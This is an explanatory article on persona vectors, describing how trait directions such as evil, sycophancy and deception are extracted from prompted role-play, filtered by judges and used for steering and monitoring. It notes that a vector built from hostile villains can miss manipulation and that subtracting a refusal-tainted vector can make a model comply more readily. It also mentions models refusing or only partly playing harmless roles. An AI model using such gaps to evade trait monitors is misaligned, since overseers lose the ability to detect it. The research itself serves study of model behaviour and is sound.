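# Persona vectors made from prompted role-play, and how they depend on the quality of the performance

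## What is a persona vector, and why is it made from role-play?

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in July 2025, along with an automatic procedure for finding them. Developers can use a persona vector to strengthen or weaken a trait while the model writes, to watch for the trait during further training, or to filter out training data likely to instil it. To find the vector, the procedure has the model role-play, showing the trait under one instruction and avoiding it under another. It then subtracts the average activations of the trait-free answers from those of the trait-showing answers. If the model acts out the trait poorly, the resulting vector may not represent it well.

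In this research, a trait is a single disposition that researchers define with a short description and a scoring rubric. A persona is the whole character that a model presents in its replies, with many traits. The name "persona vector" is slightly inaccurate because each vector represents one trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that researchers use persona, trait, role and character more or less interchangeably.

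### Activations, directions and steering

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task as predicting which token is likely to follow a sequence, assuming the sequence came from the same body of human text as the training data. The system draws one token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

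The model makes each prediction using a stack of layers, and it keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's list. This list is called the residual stream, and its numbers are the activations from which persona vectors are made. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, each list has 1,600 numbers.

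A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change, with some entries going up and others down in set proportions. The working assumption behind persona vectors is that a trait such as evil has a direction of this kind, so that activations lie further along it when the model writes evil text. Researchers test the assumption by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

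h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, v is the vector, and α is a number the experimenter chooses. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered a model with a vector for carelessness, and a second language model, the judge, scored how careless the answers were from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 2.8 without steering to 83.8 at α = 1 and 96.2 at α = 2.

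In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' running example, a user asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that has a lot of cash inside. Their evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet, because the neighbours ought to have been more careful. A decent character would say to return the wallet with all the cash. The same model can write both answers, depending on its system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave. An eliciting prompt asks for the evil character, and a suppressing prompt asks for the decent one.

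Both answers are about a wallet, a neighbour and some money, so the parts of the activations that represent those things should mostly cancel in the subtraction, and the difference in character should remain. A single pair of answers would also leave many accidental differences, such as one answer being longer or blunter, so the method averages over many questions and several wordings of each instruction.

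### From word pairs to performances

Researchers were making vectors by subtraction before persona vectors existed, and the early versions needed no role-play. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference in activations at one layer, and added it to the model's activations while it continued a new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They called the technique activation addition. It also worked for topics. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without it.

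*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced role-play as a way to find a direction for honesty. The prompt told the model "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", or an honest person in the matching case. The researchers then supplied true sentences as the reply, instead of having the model write its own, and recorded the model's activations at each token. The resulting direction distinguished the honest instruction from the dishonest one with over 90% accuracy on new examples. Adding it made the model truthful even when the prompt asked for a lie, and subtracting it made the model say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. Because the researchers supplied the replies, the method depended little on whether the model could compose a convincing lie.

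Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, thought that a vector from one pair of prompts was too noisy and failed on too many behaviours. They used hundreds of multiple-choice questions per behaviour instead. One asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the other answer. The two versions differ by a single token, and the vector is the average difference in activations at that token. Again, the model writes nothing. The method needs a dataset for every behaviour. They used existing collections of questions for most of their seven behaviours, but had to generate new ones with GPT-4 for hallucination and refusal.

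That work did use system prompts, but as another way to control the model, for comparison with the vector. The researchers wrote one prompt asking for each behaviour and one asking for its opposite. On questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or modification, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. The system prompt asking for corrigibility raised this to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

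Chen and colleagues used system prompts to produce the vector. Their pipeline, as Feng and colleagues restate it, starts from a description of the trait. A strong language model turns the description into paired system prompts, questions and a scoring rubric. The model under study then answers the questions under those prompts, and the vector is computed from its answers. Nobody has to collect or label examples of a trait such as evil, or train anything.

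The method has spread largely because of this convenience. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to map 275 roles and then 240 traits, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reuses the list of 240 to build directions for shaping a model's training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) covered 53 traits in four domains, including some from clinical psychology, such as a therapist's habit of reassuring a patient too early. Describing that habit in a sentence is much easier than assembling a labelled dataset for it.

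The convenience of role-play matters only if acting out a trait is related to having it, and there are decent reasons to expect that it is. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is always playing a part, since a model trained on novels, interviews and forum posts continues a conversation in whatever character the text so far suggests. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this idea to explain how AI assistants arise. In their view, the model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the long first phase of predicting text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They point to evidence that the model uses the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters. For instance, when researchers inject representations that are active on text in which people are sycophantic, the Assistant becomes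 sycophantic.

Two results on vectors are consistent with this account. Lu and colleagues fed the same role-play transcripts to Gemma 2 27B before and after its training as an assistant, and the main axes along which the roles differed were nearly identical. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from early in the pre-training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, and found that they still steered the finished assistant. So the directions probably exist before a model is trained as an assistant, and a prompt for an evil character can activate directions that are already there. These results don't show whether a given performance does activate them, and Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how complete their account is.

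### How a performance can fail

The researcher decides what the trait looks like in the multiple-choice method, but in role-play this depends on the model, because the activations come from answers that it wrote. Anything the model does under the eliciting prompt can go into the average. When given the wallet question, it might decline to answer in character, say that an evil person would keep the money and then urge the user to return it, or cackle and threaten to burn the neighbour's house down. Including these answers would pull the vector towards refusal, hedging or pantomime. To prevent this, the pipeline uses a judge to score each answer and keeps only those above a threshold, but this filtering can't supply good performances if the model doesn't produce them.

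Sometimes the model refuses to play the role. Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused to produce any evil answers when the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left one side of the subtraction empty. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, if fewer than five answers on either side pass the judge's filter, the pipeline uses all the answers unfiltered. It used this fallback for only one trait, evil.

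Reluctance also comes in degrees. The judge that Lu and colleagues used sorted answers into full, partial and no role-play. In full role-play, the model takes on the part and never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play, it shows some features of the part but still calls itself an AI. Partial role-play is common even for harmless parts. For example, models told to be a lawyer often introduced themselves as a language model that can offer legal advice. Lu and colleagues thought the difference was large enough to compute separate vectors for full and partial versions of the same role.

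A model may also be unable to play the role, which is clearest in models too early in training to have learned to refuse. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to extract vectors from 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B taken during pre-training. A model at that stage does not follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex, who means to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do on finding the wallet. The earliest snapshots gave no vector because their text was either incoherent or showed no sign of the trait. Extraction began to work after about 0.22% of pre-training. Humour emerged much later than evil, and only barely by the end, which the researchers attribute to jokes requiring a subtler command of language. They caution that the direction may already exist before the model can write well enough for anyone to extract it, and this caution applies whenever a model is unable to play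 a role.

The hardest failure to catch is a fluent performance of the wrong trait. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how models play fictional characters, without extracting any vectors. In one scene between two scheming rulers, the character descriptions call for manipulation and deceit, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. If so, a model's unwillingness to play a trait can look like a lack of skill. In the wallet example, a manipulative character might return the wallet with half the cash gone and a show of concern, and earn the neighbour's gratitude. A rubric that measures only how evil an answer is would probably score an openly aggressive villain just as highly, so that answer would pass the filter.

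A convincing performance can also differ, inside the model, from behaviour that arises without instruction. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared cases in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was told to deceive with cases in which the scenario only gave it an incentive. The cosine between the directions for the two kinds of deception, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.519 for made-up facts and 0.435 for facts left out. Chance would give about 0.011. The two kinds therefore have a good deal in common in this model, but a vector made from instructed deception still points well away from the direction for spontaneous deception. Some of the gap comes from the scenarios rather than the deception, because the cosine rose when Luikham removed the component that separates the two sets of prompts.

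## How is the vector computed?

The procedure starts with a trait description, which determines which version of the trait the model has to perform. These descriptions vary in length. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes altruism in one sentence, as benefiting other people, often at some sacrifice to oneself, without expecting anything back. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer definition of evil, which includes malice and hatred as motives and satisfaction in human pain. Someone who keeps a neighbour's cash out of greed would only partly fit this definition.

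### Writing the prompts and questions

Given the description, a language model usually writes five pairs of system prompts and forty questions. Researchers use twenty of the questions to compute the vector and keep the other twenty to test it. The questions are meant to bring out the trait without asking for it. The question about the lost wallet is one of those for evil. For hallucination, Zeng and colleagues ask for the main points of an unpublished paper by Einstein on telepathy, which can lead the model to make some up.

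Most of the system prompts are a sentence or two long. Here is one sentence from each side of three real pairs:

| Trait | Eliciting prompt | Suppressing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | "Use deception and cruelty as tools in your responses." | "Be honest and kind in your responses." |
| Hallucination | "Specificity is more important than accuracy." | "Only provide details and specifics that you can verify." |
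| Altruism | "Emphasize selfless choices." | "Emphasize choices that maximize personal advantage and minimize personal sacrifice." |

The altruism pair comes from Sun and Zhang. The other two come from Chen and colleagues' published prompts, which Izawa and colleagues reprint. In the reprint, every eliciting prompt begins by telling the model that it is an assistant with the named trait, such as an evil assistant, and every suppressing prompt begins by telling it that it is a helpful assistant. Zeng and colleagues use a similar opening, which is one way the word "evil" could get into a prompt that gpt-oss-20b refuses.

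The suppressing prompt matters too, because the vector runs from the suppressed answers to the elicited ones. For evil, the suppressing prompt describes roughly how a chatbot normally behaves. For altruism, it is an instruction to be selfish, so the vector should run from selfish to altruistic. But in Sun and Zhang's experiments, Qwen 2.5-7B behaved much the same in economic games with the selfish prompt as with no prompt. Subtracting the altruism vector also had weak and erratic effects. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be selfish in these games by default, or that selfishness may have its own direction instead of being the reverse of altruism.

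A language model writes the prompts, so its skill at writing them could affect the vector. Feng and colleagues tested this in their February 2026 paper, PERSONA. They had four models write prompts for LLaMA-3-8B, steered it with the resulting vectors, and scored it on PersonalityBench, an existing benchmark for personality control.

| Model that wrote the prompts | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
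| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a frontier model to write the prompts, since even the lowest score beats the 8.39 they got from prompting for the personality. But using the smallest model's prompts instead of Claude's cuts the vectors' advantage over plain prompting by more than half, from 1.21 points to 0.54.

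This test varied who wrote the role-play instructions, but LLaMA-3-8B gave every performance, so the results don't show what happens when the performing model is weaker or less compliant. Writing an instruction to be careless is probably much easier than giving believably careless answers to twenty questions. The traits were also the ten poles of the Big Five personality dimensions, such as outgoing and calm, and a chatbot has little reason to refuse most of them.

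### Collecting and judging the answers

The target model answers every question under every prompt. Five pairs of prompts and twenty questions give 200 answers, half from each side of the pairs. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used forty questions to get 400 answers, and Sun and Zhang used fifty moral dilemmas to get 500.

The judge is usually OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. It receives the definition of the trait, the question and the answer, and it returns a score from 0 to 100 or marks the answer as a refusal. Different judges tend to agree. When Feng and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same steered answers for inventiveness, the averages were 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8. This agreement gives some confidence in the scores for how strongly a trait shows, but all three judges used the same rubric, so they would all miss anything it overlooks.

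The judge also scores coherence. In Sun and Zhang's wording, text that is not valid English scores 0, rambling scores 50, and an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question scores 100. The judge must ignore whether the answer is correct, but must also reserve the top score for answers without hallucinations. When the trait is hallucination, a model that invents facts as instructed may therefore lose marks for coherence.

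Researchers then drop answers that score too low for the trait or for coherence. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 on both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also require a pass on both scores.

Reruns differ in how they filter the answers. Karny and colleagues filter each side separately, keeping answers to eliciting prompts that score above 50 for the trait and answers to suppressing prompts that score below 50. Sun and Zhang keep a pair of answers to the same question only if the elicited answer scores at least 50 and the suppressed answer scores below 50, so an answer that misses its threshold also removes its partner.

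### From answers to a vector

For each answer that survives, researchers record the residual stream at every token and average it. If the answer has T tokens, with activations h₁ to h_T at some layer, its average is

a = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

The persona vector at that layer is the mean of these averages on the trait-showing side minus their mean on the trait-free side:

v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻)

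Because the averaging happens within each answer first, a one-line answer counts as much as a long one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the residual stream had two entries instead of thousands, and that the first entry tracked malice and the second tracked money. (Real entries rarely have such tidy meanings.) The evil answer to the wallet question has three tokens, with activations (4, 5), (6, 7) and (5, 6), which average to (5, 6). A second question asks how to welcome a new colleague and has little to do with money. The four averages are as follows:

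| Question | System prompt | Score for evil | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wallet | Eliciting | 90 | (5, 6) |
| Lost wallet | Suppressing | 2 | (1, 6) |
| New colleague | Eliciting | 75 | (7, 2) |
| New colleague | Suppressing | 5 | (3, 2) |

The evil answers have a mean of (6, 4) and the decent answers a mean of (2, 4), so the vector is their difference, (4, 0). The money component is zero because both sets include answers to both questions.

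Suppose the evil answer about the colleague was only mildly evil and scored 30. Karny and colleagues' rule removes that answer but keeps the decent one. The evil mean becomes (5, 6), the decent mean stays at (2, 4), and the vector is (3, 2). The vector now points partly towards money because the only remaining evil answer is about a wallet, while the decent mean still includes the answer about the colleague. Sun and Zhang's rule removes both answers about the colleague, so the vector is (5, 6) − (1, 6) = (4, 0).

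Filtering in pairs keeps the topics balanced, but it discards good answers whose partners failed. With hundreds of answers, filtering each one separately should do little harm if failures are spread evenly across the questions. Failures may be uneven, though, because a model is more likely to refuse when a question invites serious harm.

*SYNC* (2026) also describes a version that fits the vector by training, using the probabilities the model assigns to the trait-showing and trait-free answers. Unlike subtraction, this version needs a separate training run for each persona.

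### Which tokens to average

The usual reason for averaging over the answer, given in *SYNC*, is that a persona belongs to a response as a whole and not to any single token. Wu and Henriksson also compute vectors from all the prompt tokens and from the last prompt token alone, but they use the vector from the answer tokens in their experiments.

The choice of token position affects how much the quality of the role-play matters. At the last prompt token, the model has processed the instruction but has not yet written anything, so a vector taken there would reflect how the model represents the instruction. A model that understands the part but plays it badly might still produce a good vector. If researchers instead average activations over the answer, the vector depends directly on the performance.

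Karny and colleagues use both positions. They build their vectors from answers written by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To predict a chatbot's personality before it writes anything, they then measure how far the activations at the last token of a user's system prompt lie along each vector. They checked the predictions by generating system prompts that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the eight traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. They used the same comparison to choose the layer, so these figures are probably slightly too high. Even so, for some traits, vectors made from role-played answers seem to work on prompts too.

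A model that reasons before it answers may use its reasoning to discuss the instruction instead of following it. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages over only the tokens that come after the reasoning.

### Choosing a layer

The calculation gives a vector for every layer, but researchers usually steer at only one layer. Feng and colleagues tried five of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten personality vectors and a steering coefficient of 1.

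| Layer | Average score, ten traits | Score for carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 |

The answers gave a very strong vector for carelessness at layer 20, but a researcher who used the same answers only at layer 15 or 25 might have concluded that the model had no usable one. The coefficient was the same at every layer, so a larger one might have made the vectors from some of the other layers work.

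Izawa and colleagues studied the same model, and their results suggest why layer 20 stands out. They found that the persona vector's direction changes sharply at layer 20, then stays nearly constant up to the last layer. Most of the change comes from three of that layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows a similar change at layer 14. Steering only these few heads kept the text more coherent than steering the whole residual stream.

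A thorough search for the best layer is slow. Zeng and colleagues tested five layers and six coefficients for each trait, which took almost ten hours per trait on a single GPU for Qwen3-8B. The best layer was most often 20 in that model and 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Many reruns fix the layer in advance instead. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports results for fifty behaviours, all at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and Henriksson choose a layer near the middle of each model and use it for every trait. For gpt-oss-20b they chose layer 12, which is earlier than the layer Zeng and colleagues most often found best, so their vectors for that model may be weaker.

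Choosing a layer may take less compute if the layers are first ranked by how clearly the activations of the two groups separate, as in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Agrawal, 2026). The ranking needs no extra runs of the model because those activations already exist. Trying only the three top-ranked layers recovered a median of 97% of the best gain available from all 22. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, and the ranking may work less well for answers that the model writes itself.

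### Adding the vector

To steer the model, researchers add αv to the residual stream at the chosen layer for each token the model writes. Setting α to 1 adds the full average gap between the evil and the decent answers. With the vector (4, 0) from the example, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (6, 5) when α is 1, and (0, 5) when α is −0.5.

Most reruns use coefficients of up to about 3. Zeng and colleagues stop at 2.5, and *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) covers 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Sun and Zhang used coefficients from −5 to 5. In one of their games, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at a coefficient of 3. At more extreme values, its stated reasons no longer matched its final choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

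Steering with a persona vector does not reproduce the eliciting prompt's effect, because it adds the same amount at every token, while the prompt affects some tokens much more than others. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took answers that a model had written under an eliciting prompt and ran the same text through it with and without that prompt. Since the text was identical, any difference in the activations came from the prompt. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and they saw the same pattern with other traits and models. A persona vector does not capture this variation because extraction averages over all the tokens.

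Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a small function that uses each token's activations to set the steering strength at that token. This outperformed existing activation steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when they compared only highly coherent text. So ordinary steering can work poorly because of how researchers apply the vector, even if the role-play used to make it was good.

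It is also hard to compare coefficients between models, because the typical size of the residual stream differs. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran into this with their snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, where the size changed a great deal during pre-training. They scaled the vector to match:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, and μ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer in the steered model. Dividing by ‖v‖ leaves only the direction, so c sets the size of the push as a fraction of the residual stream's average length. In the example, ‖v‖ is 4. If μ is 6 and c is 0.5, the push has a length of 3, and the token at (2, 5) moves to (5, 5).

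Wu and Henriksson used unscaled vectors with a coefficient of 2 in all three models, which makes one of their results harder to interpret. They had the models write short answers to school questions and graded the answers from 0 to 1. Steering towards a trait changed the grades by 0.172 on average for Qwen3-4B, but by only 0.021 for Qwen3-32B. The larger model may be harder to steer, or the same coefficient may have produced a smaller change relative to its residual stream.

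Scaling discards the vector's length, which is a drawback for anyone interested in the role-play. Suppose the model had played evil weakly, so that the gap between the two sides was (2, 0) instead of (4, 0). Without scaling, a coefficient of 1 would move the token at (2, 5) only to (4, 5), so the weak performance would produce weak steering. With scaling, the token would still move to (5, 5), as it did after the stronger performance.

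## What does a poor performance do to the vector?

A half-hearted performance may only shorten the vector, which a larger coefficient can make up for. Refusals do more damage because they differ from the trait-free answers in a way unrelated to the trait, and the subtraction keeps that difference in the vector too.

### Refusals in the average

Suppose the model answers in character in a fraction p of its responses to the eliciting prompts, with mean activation a, and refuses in the rest, with mean activation r. The answers to the suppressing prompts have mean activation b. Without a filter, the vector is

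v = p(a − b) + (1 − p)(r − b)

Here a − b is the vector the researcher wants, and r − b is a vector for refusing. To illustrate how they compete, suppose the residual stream has two entries, one tracking malice and the other refusal, with a − b = (4, 0) and r − b = (0, 3).

| Share of answers in character (p) | Vector | Cosine with (4, 0) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | (3, 0.75) | 0.97 | 3.1 |
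| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | (1, 2.25) | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| 0 | (0, 3) | 0.00 | 3.0 |

If a quarter of the answers are refusals, the vector is still nearly right, but if three quarters are, it points mostly towards refusing. The vector's length is a poor indicator of this problem, because it is about the same at p = 0.25 as at p = 0.5.

Adding the vector from the p = 0.25 row pushes the model more than twice as far towards refusing as towards malice. The steered model might mostly refuse, and a researcher could conclude that the trait can't be steered. A developer might subtract the vector to make a model less malicious, but this also pushes the model away from refusing, so it may comply with requests it should refuse.

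The damage depends on how much a refusal differs from the suppressed answers. For the wallet question, the suppressed answer is friendly advice to return the cash, which is very different from a refusal. If a question invites serious harm, the model may refuse under both prompts. Then r is close to b, the unwanted term nearly vanishes, and the refusals mostly shorten the vector.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this mixture in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They computed vectors for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, using 800 pairs of contrasting answers for each, then replaced a growing share of the pairs with pairs for a different behaviour. The result is a weighted average of two vectors, as in the formula above. Across three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, steering mostly kept working until 10% to 20% of the pairs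 had been replaced, and could deteriorate badly beyond that. The vector also tilted towards the injected behaviour, and the steered model usually showed more of that behaviour, except in a few cases with the two larger models.

Anderson and colleagues warn that the injected behaviour may go unnoticed because the intended one still responds to steering. The same could happen with role-play. Researchers usually score steered answers for the trait and coherence, and a vector with a modest refusal component could pass both checks.

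They also tried replacing both sides of pairs with random strings of characters. This made the vector shorter but hardly changed its direction. Whatever the random strings had in common cancelled out because they were on both sides. Poor role-play mostly affects the eliciting side, so nothing on the other side cancels it, and incoherent answers there could change the direction more than the random strings did.

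Collecting about ten times as many pairs made the results vary less from run to run but didn't remove the bias. A robust average, which gives less weight to points far from the centre, removed much of the bias when the two behaviours pointed in different directions. It was less dependable when they were similar, and in one case it moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour. It would also fail for a model that refuses most of the time, because the refusals would then be at the centre.

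Some mixed sets still give a useful vector. When Zeng and colleagues prompted a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b to be evil, its answers averaged 55.6 out of 100 for evil, with a standard deviation of 41.0, so many answers were near one end of the scale or the other. The resulting vector raised the original model's average score for evil to 61.6 at the best setting. The low-scoring answers may have been decent ones instead of refusals, which would have made the vector shorter without changing its direction much.

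### What filtering repairs

In the invented example, a judge that removes every refusal restores the vector to (4, 0) for any p above zero. When p = 0, as with gpt-oss-20b and the word "evil", no responses remain to average.

The filter shrinks the sample, leaving 10 answers if only 10 of the model's 100 are in character. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the average of 10 answers has about 3.2 times the error of the average of 100. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a matching result for the difference of two means, showing that as the sample size N on one side grows, the variance from that side falls in proportion to 1/N. The suppressing side keeps its 100 answers, so the error in the whole vector grows less, by a factor of about 2.3 if both sides are equally variable. The error could be larger in practice, because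 the remaining 10 answers may all come from the two or three questions that the model answered in character.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compares vectors made from small samples with vectors made from 500 pairs, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. With supplied multiple-choice answers, the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.9 for most behaviours with 100 pairs, and 0.95 with 150. When the prompts instead told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, and no answer followed, ten pairs were enough to exceed 0.95 for most behaviours.

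Those instructions resemble the ones used for persona vectors, but Braun recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Answers that a model writes are more varied and probably need a larger sample. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tested sample size for a different kind of direction, which helps reasoning models finish their answers after researchers have removed many of their weights. Fifty examples per side worked about as well as 100 or the full set. In one test, steering raised the share of finished answers from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%, depending on the sample size.

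A larger sample may also allow stronger steering. In their study of fifty behaviours, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) varied the number of examples used to make each vector. Vectors from small samples worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger samples kept improving as the coefficient rose. The paper's example is a vegan persona.

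Closeness to the large-sample vector shows only that a vector is stable, though. A thousand refusals would give a very stable vector for refusing.

Researchers commonly require a trait score of at least 50, but direct comparisons of different thresholds are hard to find. Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that a judge that lets through one refusal in ten should do little harm. A stricter threshold would remove more hedged answers, but it would also shrink the sample further, and it might favour theatrical villains over subtle ones if the judge scores the theatrical ones higher.

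Filtering by a threshold cannot add a form of the trait that the model never performs. Suppose evil answers can be hostile or manipulative, and the second entry tracks hostility instead of refusal. Relative to the decent answers, hostile ones average (4, 3) and manipulative ones (4, −3), so an even mix gives the vector (4, 0). A model that plays only hostile villains gives (4, 3), whose cosine with (4, 0) is 0.8. The error is the same as when half of the answers were refusals, but here every answer passes the filter.

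A developer who monitors a model with this vector would measure how far the model's activations lie along it. The hostile answers would score 5 and the equally malicious manipulative answers only 1.4, so the monitor would be worse at detecting manipulation, the kind of evil that the model didn't perform in the role-play.

The form of the performance seems to carry over to the steered text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil through description, dialogue and narration, and had GPT-4.1 sort the steered answers by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's roots of evil. In Apertus-8B, another open model, vectors from dialogue produced more sadism and a good deal of what Baumeister calls threatened egotism, or aggression from wounded pride. All the answers in this comparison scored above 50 for evil, so the score alone would not have revealed the difference.

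### How the Assistant Axis study graded role-play

In their January 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The judge gave an answer 3 for full role-play, 2 for partial role-play, 1 if the model said it could not be the role but could help with related tasks, and 0 for a refusal.

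They discarded answers without role-play and averaged the partial and full performances separately, so the robot role could yield both a "somewhat robot" vector and a "fully robot" vector. They kept a role if at least ten answers fell into one of these two categories, so a role could qualify with less than 1% of its answers in character.

Each role could yield two vectors, so each model could have produced 550. The trait vectors in the last column come from a separate run with 240 traits.

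| Model | Role vectors kept (of 550) | Role vectors missing | Trait vectors kept (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 102 | 239 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 87 | 240 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 173 | 240 |

A role vector can be missing because the model played the role well. A model that always played a pirate fully would have no partial pirate vector, and a model that always insisted on being an AI would have no full pirate vector. Llama 3.3 70B has the most missing vectors, but the totals don't show whether it committed to its roles more or less often than the other models.

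The full and partial vectors probably differ in how close they stay to the model's normal character. Lu and colleagues computed a direction called the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average of the full role vectors from the average activation of the model behaving normally. They then took 50 roles that models tend to play only partially and steered the models away from the Assistant end of this axis. With moderate steering, the models took on the roles more fully. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

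So at least part of the difference between partial and full role-play seems to lie along the Assistant Axis. This may not matter much for a debugger persona, since the model can give the same advice whether it calls itself a debugger or an assistant. It matters more for an evil persona, because a model that stays close to its usual character is also likely to express less malice.

For the 240 traits, Lu and colleagues used paired prompts and a score from 0 to 100. They kept a trait if at least ten pairs had a score gap of 50 or more. They describe these as pairs of system prompts, but each trait has only five such pairs, so they presumably mean pairs of answers.

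All but one trait passed in Gemma 2 27B, and every trait passed in the other two models. This is limited evidence of good role-play, because each trait needed only ten of its 1,200 or more pairs of answers to succeed. The rule also selects whole traits, not individual answers. If the failed answers stayed in the average, a trait could pass with ten good pairs and still get a vector made mostly from bad performances.

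### Why some vectors steer unreliably

A clean set of answers doesn't guarantee a vector that works. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering made the target behaviour more likely on average, but it had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the type of prompt used to make the vector. None of those vectors came from answers that the model wrote itself, so poor acting can't be the only reason steering fails.

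Braun found that a vector's reliability depends on how well the individual examples agree. Each pair of answers gives a difference in activations, and the vector is the average of those differences. Agreement is the average cosine between each difference and the vector. When agreement is low, no single direction represents the behaviour well. Behaviours with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

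Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of trait-showing activations + variance of trait-free activations)

The ratio's correlation with steering success was 0.76, and agreement among the differences predicted success nearly as well. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known direction plus random noise. In this simulation, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. This suggests that a low ratio indicates a badly estimated vector. But the simulation didn't model the effect of refusals, which all push the vector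 the same way.

Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their fifty behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.045 with steering success. They measured the size of the gap without dividing it by the scatter, which may explain part of the disagreement. They describe the gap in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. If they used trait scores, their result applies directly to role-play, because it would mean that a greater contrast between the two performances did not lead to better steering.

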